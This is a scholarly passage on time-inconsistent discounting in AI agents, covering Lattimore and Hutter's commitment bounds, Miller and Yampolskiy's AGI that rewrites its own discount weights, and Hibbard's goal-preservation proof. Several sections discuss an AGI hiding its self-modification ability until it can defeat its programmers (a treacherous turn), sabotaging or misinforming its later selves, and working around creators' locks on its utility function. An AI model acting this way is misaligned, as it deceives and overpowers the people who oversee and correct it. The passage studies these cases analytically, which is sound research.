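Lattimore and Hutter call the problem of choosing between equilibria surprisingly understudied and see it as a further reason to use consistent discounting. Economists had already worked on the problem. Asheim (1997) argued in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency* that consistent planning needs a stricter requirement than subgame perfection. One such requirement is reconsideration-proofness, which Narayana Kocherlakota proposed in 1996 and Nozawa (2015) explains in *A Computation Procedure for Reconsideration-Proof Equilibria*. Under it, a subgame-perfect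 policy must give the acting self the same value after every history, because a self due to receive less would otherwise switch to the better continuation. The agent then chooses a policy with the highest value among those that satisfy this condition. Neither policy of the look-ahead agent qualifies, because the available rewards rise from step to step.

*Revision proofness* (Ales and Sleet, 2014) instead requires a policy to withstand joint deviations by several selves. This rules out some policies that rely on the threat of a bad outcome. In an important class of games, however, many, and sometimes all, subgame-perfect paths can still meet this requirement if the policy specifies suitable responses to deviations.

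The answer is clearer for some agents that only have to decide when to stop. *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* (Huang and Zhou, 2017) assumes that δ(i)·δ(j) is never more than δ(i + j), where δ(n) is the weight of a reward n steps away. Hyperbolic and present-biased discounting both satisfy this. Under some additional continuity conditions, one equilibrium is then at least as good for every self as any other equilibrium, so the selves have no reason to disagree about which to follow.

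The two-step window violates the assumption, because δ(1)·δ(1) = 1 and δ(2) = 0. The agent's selves disagree about the two equilibria, since self 1 gets more from the even policy and self 2, if the agent has not yet collected the reward, gets more from the odd one.

Huang and Zhou also show why an equilibrium may have to treat identical situations differently at different steps. In their example, an agent can stop for a reward of 1 or wait. Each time it waits, the available reward has a one-half chance of rising permanently to 2. The weight of a reward is 3/4 after one step and then falls very steeply.

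When the reward is still 1, the agent's best choice depends on what its next self will do. If the next self will stop whatever happens, waiting is worth 3/4 × 1.5 = 1.125, so the agent should wait. If all later selves will wait for the reward of 2, waiting now is worth little more than 3/4, so the agent should stop. So no rule that makes the same choice at every step can be an equilibrium. But alternating between stopping and waiting can be an equilibrium, as it is for the agent with the two-step window. This is consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem because their policies may depend on the whole history.

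### Choices that fit no single set of weights

Lattimore and Hutter show that a sophisticated agent does not always behave like an ordinary agent with some compromise set of discount weights, although the saver with logarithmic utility did.

In the counterexample, the agent starts in one of two games, chosen at random. One is the three-step game above, and the other is the same game with the immediate reward reduced from 3 to 1. The agent's weights are the same as before but shifted one step later, because the random choice takes up the first step.

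In the original game, the agent takes the 4 because it knows that its successor would give in to temptation. In the altered game, the successor will wait for the last reward, so the agent continues and gets 1, 1 and 3. To produce both choices, a single set of weights would have to make the 4 worth more than the sequence 1, 1, 3 in one game and less in the other, which is impossible. If the weights made the two exactly equal, however, the agent could choose either.

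The two games differ only in the size of a reward that the agent never takes. That size matters because it determines whether the agent can rely on its successor. If the agent could bind its successor, it would choose 1, 1, 3 in both games, and its behaviour would fit a single set of weights, the weights it had when it committed.

### A limit on what binding can gain

Selves that nearly agree should have little reason to bind one another. Lattimore and Hutter's second theorem makes this precise. Let Δₖ be the total difference between the weights of self k and self k + 1 over all the dates that are still to come for self k + 1:

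Δₖ = sum over all i > k of |dᵏᵢ − dᵏ⁺¹ᵢ|.

The first self's regret is the value of its best plan minus the value of what the naive agent actually does, both by the first self's weights. With rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem states that

regret ≤ ε + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ₋₁,

where t is the first step from which no policy could still bring the first self more than ε.

The bound follows from comparing each self with the next. Suppose that from step t − 1 onwards the agent carries out the plan it has at that step, which changes the value to the first self by at most ε. A self's shortfall is how much worse the agent's behaviour is than that self's plan, measured by that self's weights. Measuring the first self's shortfall by the second self's weights instead changes it by at most Δ₁, because no reward is larger than 1. By those weights, the second self's plan is at least as good as the first self's,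 so the behaviour falls at least as far short of it. The first self's shortfall is therefore at most Δ₁ plus the second self's. In the same way, the second self's shortfall is at most Δ₂ plus the third self's, and so on until step t − 1, where the shortfall is zero because the agent follows its plan.

The 2011 version of the theorem had an extra term for the distance between the weights of self 1 and self t, and it omitted the proof for lack of space. The journal version removes that term and includes a proof.

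The bound also limits the value of commitment, because the regret equals what the first self could gain by binding its naive successors to its plan. If the environment ends at a known step, a similar comparison gives the same limit for a sophisticated agent, which follows a subgame-perfect policy.

Rescaling a self's weights changes the bound but not the self's behaviour, so the best scale is the one that gives the lowest bound. In the three-step example, dividing the second self's weights by 3 gives [∗, 1, 1/3], which differs from the first self's [2, 1, 2] by 5/3 over the last two steps. Rewards at those steps go up to 3 rather than 1, so the first self can gain at most 3 × 5/3 = 5 from binding. The actual gain is 4 with a naive successor and 1 for a sophisticated agent. For a geometric discounter, the right scale makes every Δₖ zero, so commitment gains it nothing.

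Lattimore and Hutter prove that the regret can come arbitrarily close to the bound. They imagine an agent that ignores the present step and weights every later step before a final date by 1. At each step it can enter a stream that gives a reward of slightly less than 1 per step, or pass and enter a slightly better stream at the next step. By passing, it loses only the present reward, which it ignores, so it keeps passing. It ends up with no reward that its first self values, although that self expected nearly the maximum.

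The loss can also come close to the bound when the selves differ very little. Suppose the first self gives steps 2 and 3 the weights 1 and 0.9, while the second self gives them 1 and 0.89. If the second self can have a reward of 0.891 at step 2 or a reward of 1 at step 3, it takes the 0.891. By its own weights, the first self loses 0.009, and the bound is 0.01.

For the agent with the two-step window, every Δₖ is 1 and the bound is 2. The first self's weights also total 2, so the theorem doesn't rule out a complete loss. A long window is much safer if the underlying discounting is consistent. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that has consistent weights but can calculate only N steps ahead. Each new self adds one date to the window, so Δₖ is the weight of that date, and the first self can gain at most the total weight of dates N + 1 to 2N by binding its successors.

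With a geometric factor of 0.95 and N = 100, this is about 0.12, while the first self could receive at most about 19.9. It would therefore give up at most 0.6% of that maximum to bind its successors. With N = 10, it would give up at most 60%.

Hyperbolic discounting has no such safe range. If each self uses the weights 1/(1 + delay), then Δₖ is 1 at every step, and rescaling one self's weights relative to the next makes Δₖ infinite. The bound grows by 1 with each step, while the sum of the first self's weights grows only logarithmically. The theorem therefore places no useful limit on what a hyperbolic discounter might gain by binding its later selves.

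## A hyperbolic discounter that can rewrite its own weights

A hyperbolic discounter with access to its own program can bind its later selves by changing the weights they will use. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes such a change in an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Miller and Yampolskiy knew of no earlier model of an agent that could make its own preferences consistent, and they suggest this is because people can rarely change what they want.

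In one example, an agent multiplies each payment by 1/(1 + days of delay). On Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 is worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

The example works only if the agent can't borrow. As Miller and Yampolskiy point out elsewhere in the paper, anyone who can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money geometrically at that rate. At any ordinary rate, such an agent would choose the 30 on Tuesday and borrow against it if it wanted to spend sooner. It is therefore better to treat the payments as rewards that the agent can't move between days.

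### How the rewrite works

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an advanced AI would normally protect its utility function, because a successor with different goals would do less to achieve its current goals. He allowed exceptions for dealings with other agents. For instance, an AI vulnerable to blackmail might benefit from adopting a visible dislike of giving in. Miller and Yampolskiy extend the exception to an agent's later selves, since selves with different preferences are in effect other agents.

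The agent starts out maximizing the sum of U(rₜ)/(1 + t) over all delays t, where rₜ is the amount of resources it consumes t periods from now and U(rₜ) is the utility of consuming them. The rewrite replaces the weight 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. If the agent makes the change on Monday, m is 0 that day, so its Monday preferences stay the same. On Tuesday m is 1, which gives the 16 a weight of 1/2 and the 30 a weight of 1/3.

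| | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 | 10 | plans to wait |
| Tuesday, without the rewrite | 16 | 15 | takes the 16 |
| Tuesday, after the rewrite | 8 | 10 | waits |

The Monday self would give up as much as 2 for the rewrite, the difference between 10 and 8. If the Monday self used an external lock instead, the Tuesday self would give up as much as 1 to escape it. After the rewrite, the Tuesday self can still edit its program, but it would give up nothing to undo the change because it wants to wait.

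### What the agent becomes

Suppose the agent rewrites itself on day s. On a later day k, m is k − s, and a reward on day T is T − k days away. The weight of that reward is

1/(1 + (T − k) + (k − s)) = 1/(1 + T − s).

The present day, k, cancels out, so the rewrite has turned sliding discounting into date-based discounting, in which every later self gives each date the weight that self s gave it. This satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency, with a scaling factor of 1. The selves now agree in every environment, so none would gain from another rewrite.

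Whether this counts as a change of goal depends on whether the goal is the formula in the program or the agent's ranking of dated outcomes. The formula has changed because it now includes a clock, but the ranking is the same as it was on day s. If the agent had left the formula alone, the ranking would have changed by the next morning. A hyperbolic discounter therefore can't protect both. Omohundro's reason for protecting a utility function is that a changed successor would do less for the agent's present goals, which favours protecting the ranking.

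A hyperbolic agent would not turn itself into a geometric one, even though geometric discounting is the only consistent form of sliding discounting. In the example, a geometric agent that also gave tomorrow half the weight of today would give the day after tomorrow a weight of 1/4. On Monday it would value the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 7.5, and on Tuesday it would take the 16, which the hyperbolic agent's Monday self wants to prevent. A different geometric factor could get this choice right, but it would get other choices wrong, because no geometric curve matches the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

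The terminology is also confusing. Rasmusen's *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* (2008) uses "exponential" for any discounting by calendar date, even if the rate varies from year to year. By that definition, the rewritten agent is an exponential discounter with a hyperbolic discount curve.

Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, notes that under a constant discount rate, a comparison between two future outcomes depends only on the interval between them, not on the present moment. The rewritten agent's comparisons don't depend on the present moment either, but they will always depend on the date of the rewrite.

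A LessWrong forum post had described the result seven years before the paper. In *A hypothesis concerning discounting*, abramdemski (2012) wrote that a hyperbolic discounter able to modify itself perfectly would fix its hyperbola to one point in time, and that its discounting would then flatten out over the rest of its life. Any agent with a hyperbola fixed to the calendar grows more patient in this way. After m days, the rewritten agent gives tomorrow (1 + m)/(2 + m) of today's weight, which is 0.91 after nine days and 0.99 after 99 days.

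The rewritten agent can therefore respond differently to the same offer depending on when it comes. On the day of the rewrite, it takes 16 that day over 20 the next day. Three days later it is indifferent between taking 16 immediately and waiting a day for 20, and after that it waits for the 20. These choices match its preferences on the day of the rewrite, when it already preferred 20 on day 10 to 16 on day 9, so they aren't a preference reversal. Its later selves are more patient than it was because they follow the plan it set that day.

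Theorists had already studied this kind of discounting, called power discounting, for agents like AIXI. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) describe an agent that gives step t the weight t^−β, with β above 1. If the rewritten agent counts the day of the rewrite as step 1, its weights have the same form, with β = 1. Lamont and colleagues recommend power discounting because it is time-consistent and because the agent looks further ahead as it ages, so nobody has to choose a fixed horizon.

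In another simulation, a power discounter with β = 1.01 could take a reward of 4 at any step or work for six steps towards a reward of 1,000. It took the small reward for around 100 steps, then gradually switched to the large one. The switch fits the theory, but the long wait does not. Under the stated weights, the 1,000 is worth about 164 at the first step and six small rewards are worth about 10, so an exact planner would have pursued the 1,000 from the start. The agent's early preference for the small reward probably came from the approximate planner rather than the discounting.

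Miller and Yampolskiy's formula doesn't meet the requirement that β be above 1. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, … add up to infinity, so an agent that expects to live forever would give infinite value both to a reward of 1 every day and to a reward of 1/2 every day. The rewrite has the same problem because it uses the same weights. Lattimore and Hutter suggest raising the hyperbola to a power slightly above 1, which makes the sum finite. The example still works with a power of 1.1. The agent then values the two payments at about 7.5 and 9.0 on Monday and at 16 and 14.0 on Tuesday, and rewriting the weights as 1/(1 + t + m)^1.1 restores Monday's values.

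### The same rewrite on other discount curves

The method works for any discount curve, since any list of discount weights is consistent once it is fixed to dates. The kind of agent that results still depends on the original curve.

| Weights before the rewrite, by delay | The agent after the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Geometric: 1, γ, γ², … | Behaves as before |
| Present-biased: 1, βδ, βδ², … | Discounts geometrically by δ from the next period on |
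| Hyperbolic: 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | Becomes more patient with age |
| Fixed look-ahead: 1 for H steps, then 0 | Gives no weight to anything after step H |

The present-biased agent does become a geometric discounter, because β reduces the weight of every period after the rewrite equally and so cancels out. The saver with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 had the weights 1, 1/2 and 1/2. If the first self fixes those weights, the second self gives the two remaining periods equal weight and divides the money evenly, as the first self planned.

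The rewrite has a much harsher effect on an agent that looks ahead a fixed number of steps. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to the present step and the next H − 1, and rewrites itself at step 1. Its window then stops moving, so steps 1 to H permanently have weight 1 and all later steps have weight 0. The agent that kept postponing its reward now collects it at step H.

After step H, however, the agent has no preferences. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes such a lifetime in ordinary planning problems, where the agent does not care what happens after its last step, when it has presumably stopped running. A rewritten agent may keep running, but its weights make every policy equally good, including policies that would give it a new goal.

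This future indifference also affects what the agent does before step H. Suppose the agent owns a machine that yields a reward of 0.5 at every step, and at any step it can instead scrap the machine for a single reward of 1. If the agent keeps its ten-step window, its best plan at every step is to run the machine for nine steps and scrap it on the tenth, for a total reward of 5.5. It therefore postpones the scrapping by one step each time it plans, and the machine runs forever. If the agent rewrites itself at step 1, it carries out the plan and scraps the machine at step 10.

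The rewrite raises the value of the future from 5 to 5.5 under the first self's weights, but it reduces the total reward over 100 steps from 50 to 5.5. The agent's inconsistency had preserved rewards that none of its early selves valued, and making the agent consistent gives those rewards up. A hyperbolic discounter's weights never reach zero, so there is no point beyond which it ignores rewards entirely.

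Fixing weights to dates can also give an agent that values the past a reason to pursue time travel. *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, a forum post on AI control, imagines an agent that discounts by 10% a year from a fixed date. After about 70 years, the present has only around 0.1% of the weight of that date. If the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that time travel is possible, looking for a way back may be the most valuable thing it can do. Its earlier selves would agree, so this is consistent over time. The post proposes regularly cutting the weights of past dates, without changing the agent's preferences about the future. A commenter objects that a tiny chance of success need not make another hour of research worthwhile. The incentive is also weaker after a hyperbolic rewrite, because hyperbolic weights fall much more slowly than geometric ones over long periods.

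### Which self gets to decide

The agent's selves all agree after a rewrite, but beforehand they disagree about which weights to fix. Suppose the agent can take 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. If it rewrites itself on Monday, it waits for the 30. If it rewrites itself on Tuesday, it fixes Tuesday's weight at 1 and Wednesday's at 1/2, so it takes the 16 and would still endorse that choice afterwards.

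The disagreement extends to other offers. Suppose the Wednesday payment stays at 30 and the Tuesday payment varies. An agent that rewrote itself on Sunday would wait for Wednesday unless the Tuesday payment was above 22.5. That threshold falls to 20 if the agent rewrites itself on Monday and 15 if it does so on Tuesday. The thresholds differ because each self wants all delays measured from its own day.

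If the agent gives up nothing by rewriting its weights, the first self that understands the problem and can edit the program should do so immediately, because a later self would decide with different weights. The date the agent gains this ability, which may be an accident of engineering, then permanently affects its preferences. For a hyperbolic agent, the effect is smaller for days further from the rewrite. Delaying the rewrite by one day changes the relative weight of two neighbouring days by a third if they come right after it, but by only about 0.01% if they are a hundred days away. For an agent with a fixed look-ahead, the effect doesn't shrink, because delaying the rewrite by one step moves the end of its lifetime by one step.

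Miller and Yampolskiy are not entirely clear about when the discounting clock starts. Their formula counts from the rewrite, but they later describe the clock as running from the agent's creation. The self that does the editing would want to count from the rewrite, because counting from creation would restore the discount weights of the agent's first self, which the agent no longer shares by the time of the edit.

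abramdemski suggests that the selves could also settle their disagreement the other way, with the present self accepting its future preferences instead of imposing its own. A present self that knows each later self will discount steeply can adopt a steep constant rate now, as people do when they resolve to live in the present. On this view, many discount rates could be stable, and circumstances would determine which one an agent reached. abramdemski offers this as a hypothesis about people, who have poor control over their later selves.

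Miller and Yampolskiy argue that a rational AGI would not accept its later self dividing resources differently, because if it did, its present weights would not really be its weights. This is true by definition if the agent cares only about when it gets its rewards. But an agent might also care about letting its later selves decide for themselves, as a parent can disagree with a grown child's choices without wanting to control the child. That concern would be part of its utility function, and we could not tell from the discount weights alone whether it would rewrite itself.

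### Reasons to leave the weights alone

A hyperbolic discounter has a reason to make its later selves keep its current plans, but no reason to become less impatient today. Forum discussions often assume that such an agent would correct its discounting anyway. One commenter on *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* expects self-modifying rational agents to do so quickly wherever discounting interferes with their goals, and compares them to investors who learn to take a longer view. The comparison fits an agent that misunderstands its own interests, but a hyperbolic discounter may understand its interests correctly.

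Miller and Yampolskiy are more cautious and give six reasons why an AGI might not make the change, at least at first. The simplest is that it can't, perhaps because its creators blocked changes to its utility function to preserve goals they approved of. It would still have the incentive, because the Monday self in the 16/30 example would gain 2 by making its successor wait, and it would look for another way to do that.

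They describe some unpleasant alternatives. An AGI might reduce its later self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information that self receives. The later self would know what its predecessor wanted and that its predecessor had been better placed to judge, so it might follow the old plan rather than risk a worse mistake. They acknowledge that this is dangerous for the agent, and that it fails if the later self will face too many situations for anyone to specify the right action in advance. Rewriting the weights avoids both problems because the later self keeps all its abilities and uses them for the earlier self's ends. An agent would choose sabotage only if it couldn't edit its weights or if doing so had serious drawbacks. Creators who lock an inconsistent utility function in place may therefore push the agent towards sabotage.

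An AGI might also dislike changing itself. Miller and Yampolskiy compare it to someone who wants to marry an extremely charitable person but dislikes how such people put strangers before their families. The suitor might keep the dislike because losing it would change too much of who they are. This comparison explains why an agent might tolerate a conflict between two of its present goals. It is less convincing for discount weights, because the rewrite preserves the agent's present ranking and only stops it from changing later. To refuse the rewrite, the agent would have to object to self-modification as such. Everitt and colleagues rule out that objection by assuming modification-independence, but a real system might not satisfy that assumption.

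Another reason is strategic. An AGI that gains intelligence gradually might hide its ability to modify itself until it was strong enough to defeat its programmers, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Waiting is risky for a hyperbolic discounter because the self that makes the edit will lock in its own weights, not those of the self that made the plan. The plan also requires every self in between to pass up quick rewards, which hyperbolic discounters are bad at. An agent with such a plan therefore has an unusually strong reason to rewrite itself early, provided it can do so unnoticed.

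The agent may also postpone the rewrite because making it now would sacrifice too much. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI racing to gather resources that the expansion of the universe is carrying out of reach, so that even a few nanoseconds of editing would lose some of them forever. They expect the delay to be temporary, but hyperbolic discounting can itself prolong it, because the agent gives much less weight to a loss that a later self would bear.

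Take the earlier choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, and suppose a rewrite costs 0.15 on the day the agent makes it. Today's self gains about 0.21 by ensuring that the agent waits for the $110, so the rewrite is worth its cost. But if tomorrow's self makes the rewrite, today's self counts the cost as only 0.075. A sophisticated agent can work out that the rewrite will still be worth 0.165 twelve days before the first payment, but only 0.128 a day later. The self twelve days before the payment is therefore the last one willing to make the rewrite, and all earlier selves leave it to that one. That self then fixes its own weights for every other choice as well. If each self instead assumes that the next one will make the rewrite, the agent never makes it.

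The last reason is that the rewritten formula needs a clock, and under relativity a clock runs slow if it moves fast or sits near a large mass. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that a later self only partly bound by its predecessor's wishes might fly at great speed or visit a black hole to change its elapsed time. If both the original weights and the rewritten ones use the agent's own elapsed time, the earlier self would have judged any such journey exactly as the later self does, so the later self gains nothing by deviating from the plan. A problem arises if the two use different clocks, or if some outside device enforces the plan.

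Their example of a cloned AGI is harder to dismiss. A copy that travels to another star and back experiences less time than the one that stays at home, so its weights flatten less. Suppose that 9 days have passed for the traveller since the rewrite and 99 for the copy at home. Offered a choice between 16 today and 17 tomorrow, the traveller takes the 16 and the other copy waits. They disagree even though they began with identical preferences and each has been consistent throughout. Two geometric discounters would still agree, because their patience doesn't depend on their age.

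### Whether the original weights were irrational

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent with time-inconsistent preferences can be fully rational. Economists call an agent rational if it can compare any two options, its preferences never run in a circle, and it chooses what it most prefers. A hyperbolic discounter can meet this standard at every moment. On this view, its Monday and Tuesday selves can both be rational despite having different preferences, just as two people can.

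The paper seems to have drawn no direct reply since 2019. Miller and Yampolskiy returned to the general subject with Olle Häggström in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020). It discusses an AGI whose changes to its own goals would conflict with the strong orthogonality thesis, which says roughly that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Most of the debate about whether inconsistent discounting is rational has been among economists and philosophers who were not writing about machines. Callender lists several who think it can be rational, for various reasons.

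The main argument against hyperbolic discounting is that other people can exploit the agent. Suppose the agent in the 16/30 example is due to receive the 16 on Tuesday. On Monday it would pay a trader a small fee to exchange this for 30 on Wednesday. On Tuesday it would pay another fee to change back. It ends up with the 16 it started with, minus two fees, and both selves would have preferred no trades. This works on a naive agent, but a sophisticated one that expected the Tuesday offer would refuse to trade on Monday, because it would know the exchange wouldn't last.

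Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, points out that the argument also assumes the agent discounts in the same way on Tuesday as on Monday. In Podgorski's example, an agent on Monday discounts Tuesday by 50% relative to Monday and Wednesday by 33% relative to Tuesday, which gives the first three hyperbolic weights, 1, 1/2 and 1/3. A trader can exploit the agent if on Tuesday it discounts Wednesday by 50%, but not if it becomes more patient and keeps the 33% discount. An agent that rewrites its own weights makes itself more patient in this way.

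In *Rationality and Future Discounting* (2018), the philosopher Arif Ahmed argues that the best-known defence of caring less about the distant future, that our psychological ties to our later selves weaken over time, supports only a form of discounting that others can exploit. An agent could avoid exploitation by growing more patient, but Ahmed finds this unsatisfactory and asks why the length of its past should affect how much it cares about its future. Podgorski replies that a pattern of preferences can be permissible without a positive reason in its favour. A rewritten agent's growing patience at least has an explanation, since an earlier self chose those weights so that later selves would keep to its plans. But this explanation appeals to the earlier self's interests, and Ahmed could still ask why the later self should care about them.

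Podgorski also describes another defense of exploitable agents, from Isaac Levi and Brian Hedden. They suggest that exploitability is a sign of irrationality only if the agent at some point controls all the choices that lead to the loss. Ordinary people lack that control because on Monday they decide only about Monday's trade. An agent that can rewrite its weights has it, since on Monday it can accept the exchange and make sure that its Tuesday self will refuse to reverse it. If it could do this without giving anything up and had no objection to editing itself, but left its weights alone, it would not be doing what it most prefers, so it would be irrational by Miller and Yampolskiy's own definition.

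## An agent with a constant discount rate that leaves its goals alone

Unlike a hyperbolic discounter, a geometric discounter agrees with its later selves, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself to settle a disagreement with them. Two well-known proofs that a self-modifying agent keeps its goals assume geometric discounting, so they don't apply to agents that discount inconsistently.

### Omohundro's argument

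Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, gives the informal case for goal preservation. A change to an agent's own software affects everything the agent does afterwards, so a faster algorithm helps for the rest of its life and a subtle mistake in its goals does damage for just as long. The agent therefore serves its present goals best if its future self shares them. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them, after which it works against what it used to want.

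He also expects the agent to make its goals explicit before it edits anything. Programmers may have left the goals implicit in an algorithm, and future versions of the agent will edit themselves too, so the present version needs to state clearly which goals those edits should serve. An agent with sliding discount weights would have to state whether its goal is to follow its discount formula or its present ranking of outcomes, since it can't keep both.

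The lecture discusses irrational preferences before goal preservation. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste its resources driving in circles, and others can exploit it. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to look for all such weaknesses, including ones that nobody is exploiting yet, and to remove them if doing so doesn't take too many resources. His discussion of goal preservation then assumes that AIs want to be rational. By this reasoning, a naive hyperbolic discounter, which others can also exploit, would presumably repair its discounting before protecting its utility function.

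### Rewrites that need a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built a similar principle into a design called the Gödel machine. Everitt and colleagues describe it as an agent that can rewrite any part of its source code at any step, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, quotes Schmidhuber's conclusion that the machine will rewrite its utility function only if it can first prove that the change is useful according to its present utility function. Because the gain must be strict, the machine keeps its current program when a rewrite would be only equally good.

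The rule allows an agent to change its goal whenever the change is better by its present goal. In the choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, the hyperbolic agent on Monday assigns a value of 10 to a successor that would wait and 8 to one that wouldn't. A Gödel machine with these discount weights could prove in a few lines of arithmetic that it should change them.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explain in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* that logical limits on self-reference make it hard for an agent to prove things about more complicated successors. If the agent's reasoning system is too powerful, the system becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad rewrites. If the system is too weak, the agent can't approve obviously good ones. A hyperbolic discounter that requires proof might therefore be unable to approve a rewrite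 that would benefit it. The models that follow avoid this by letting the agent compare expected values directly.

### Scoring a program that can replace itself

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes an agent modeled on AIXI whose actions include a new version of its own program. To score an action, the agent predicts the future, assuming that the program running at each step will choose that step's action. It then weights the resulting utilities using its present discounting. The weight is w(t, k), where t is the step at which the agent is deciding and k is the step at which the utility arrives. Throughout the calculation, k advances while t stays fixed.

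They use this score for four agents with different goals and weights. The last column of the table shows whether those weights meet Lattimore and Hutter's condition.

| Agent | What it values | Weight of a step | Time-consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | 1 up to m steps ahead, then 0 | No |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal once | Halves with each step of delay | Yes |
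| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions | 1 up to m steps ahead, then 0 | No |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | 1 exactly m steps ahead, otherwise 0 | No |

Ring and Orseau treat AIXI as a special case of the reinforcement-learning agent, which has the same kind of moving window as the agent that kept postponing its reward. The knowledge-seeking agent is even more extreme, because each of its selves gives weight to only one step, and that step is different for each self. Their interests still overlap more than these weights suggest, because whatever the agent has learned by one step still counts at the next.

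Ring and Orseau argue that in reasonable circumstances the reinforcement-learning agent will act to keep its own program intact. Their argument doesn't rule out that a moving window could give the agent a reason to rewrite itself, because the agent they consider can give itself the maximum reward at every step, so its preferences at different times don't conflict. The only other program available to it is a simpleton that always takes the same action. In an environment where the reward grows with delay, the agent would rate a version of itself with a fixed window above its present program.

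Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, use weights with a single index. Each step t has one weight, γₜ, and the weights of all steps add up to 1. The value of the program πₜ after a given history is

V(πₜ) = expected value of [γₜ · utility at step t + V(πₜ₊₁)],

where πₜ₊₁ is the program that πₜ chooses to run next. These are date-based weights. Orseau and Ring introduce them to keep the sum finite, but they also remove any reason for one self to bind another.

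An agent in this model may still rewrite itself all the time without changing its goal. One version has a fixed amount of computing time and memory per step, and its program receives only the latest observation as input. To remember that observation, the agent has to write it into the program that runs next.

### Hibbard's proof

Hibbard turned the informal argument for goal preservation into a short proof. In his model, a policy function π takes the history h and returns an action a′ together with the policy function π′ that will run at the next step. Its value is

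v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′),

where u(h) is the utility of the history so far and γ is a constant discount factor between 0 and 1. The value after an action is an average over the observations that might follow, weighted by their probabilities.

Hibbard's agent, π*, always returns the action and successor with the highest value. If keeping itself ties with switching to another policy function, it keeps itself. His Proposition 4 states that π* never switches, provided that γ is constant and the environment can neither read nor alter the agent's program. The proof is by contradiction:

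1. Suppose that after some history h, π* takes the action a′ and switches to a different policy function, π′. It switches only for a strict improvement, so this must be better than taking a′ and keeping itself: v(π′, ha′) > v(π*, ha′).
2. Both sides are averages over the same observations with the same probabilities. There must then be at least one observation after which π′ is strictly better than π*. Call the history at that point h′.
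3. At h′, each value is u(h′) plus γ times the value of what comes next. Subtracting u(h′) from both sides and dividing by γ shows that what π′ chooses at h′ is strictly better than what π* chooses there.
4. But π* chooses whatever has the highest value at h′, so nothing can be strictly better.

A replacement program can only help by making a better choice at some later point, but the original program would already make the best choice there.

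Hibbard adds that the agent can still learn. It uses its history to improve its model of the environment, and it uses its current model to judge rewrites by their predicted consequences.

### What the constant rate does in the proof

The proof depends on the division by γ in step 3. Before the division, the comparison uses the weights of the earlier self, which is considering the switch, but step 4 is about what the later self finds best. Under geometric discounting, the earlier self gives the steps from h′ onwards the weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, while the later self gives them 1, γ, γ² and so on. Dividing the first list by γ produces the second, so both selves rank the policies the same way, and step 4 follows.

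This is Lattimore and Hutter's rescaling condition, which hyperbolic discounting violates. A successor that waits for the 30 can be strictly better by Monday's weights, as in steps 1 and 2, while an agent that takes the 16 is choosing the best option by Tuesday's weights, as in step 4. These claims don't contradict each other, so the proof fails.

Hibbard assumes a constant discount rate, but the proof can be adapted to any time-consistent weights that are all positive. For example, if every self uses a discount factor of 0.9 between steps 1 and 2 and 0.7 between steps 2 and 3, the third line of the proof can divide by the factor for the relevant interval, and the rest stays the same. This doesn't work for Gan and colleagues' agent, whose selves apply different factors to the same interval.

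Hibbard concludes that the agent will not choose to modify its utility function or its temporal discount, which is correct for a geometric discounter. Changing its discount rule would give the agent a different successor, and no successor can do better than the agent itself. For example, if the geometric agent that plans to wait for the $110 became hyperbolic, it would take the $100, which it now values less.

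The conclusion doesn't hold for every agent in Hibbard's paper. Earlier, he lets the weight be any function of delay, provided the weights have a finite sum, and gives Ring and Orseau's four agents as examples. He switches to a constant discount factor when he discusses self-modification, explaining that his approach works best with simple recursive formulas. Only the goal-seeking agent of the four has the kind of discounting his proposition covers.

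### From one safe policy to all of them

Hibbard's agent never modifies itself partly because he instructs it to stay as it is when changing would be equally good. Everitt and colleagues point out that his result therefore shows only that at least one optimal policy avoids self-modification, which is true even for an agent that ignores how a rewrite would change its behaviour. They wanted a guarantee that nothing could go wrong under any optimal policy.

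Their realistic agent chooses an action in the world together with the name of the policy that will run next. It scores the pair as

Q₁ = expected value of [u₁ + γ · V₁(next policy)],

where u₁ is its original utility function and V₁ is the value, also measured by u₁, of what the next policy will do. The agent predicts the future using the policy it is about to install, but judges that future by the utility function it started with.

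According to the theorem, if the initial policy maximizes this score, every policy the agent later adopts will choose actions that are as good by the original score as the initial policy's choices.

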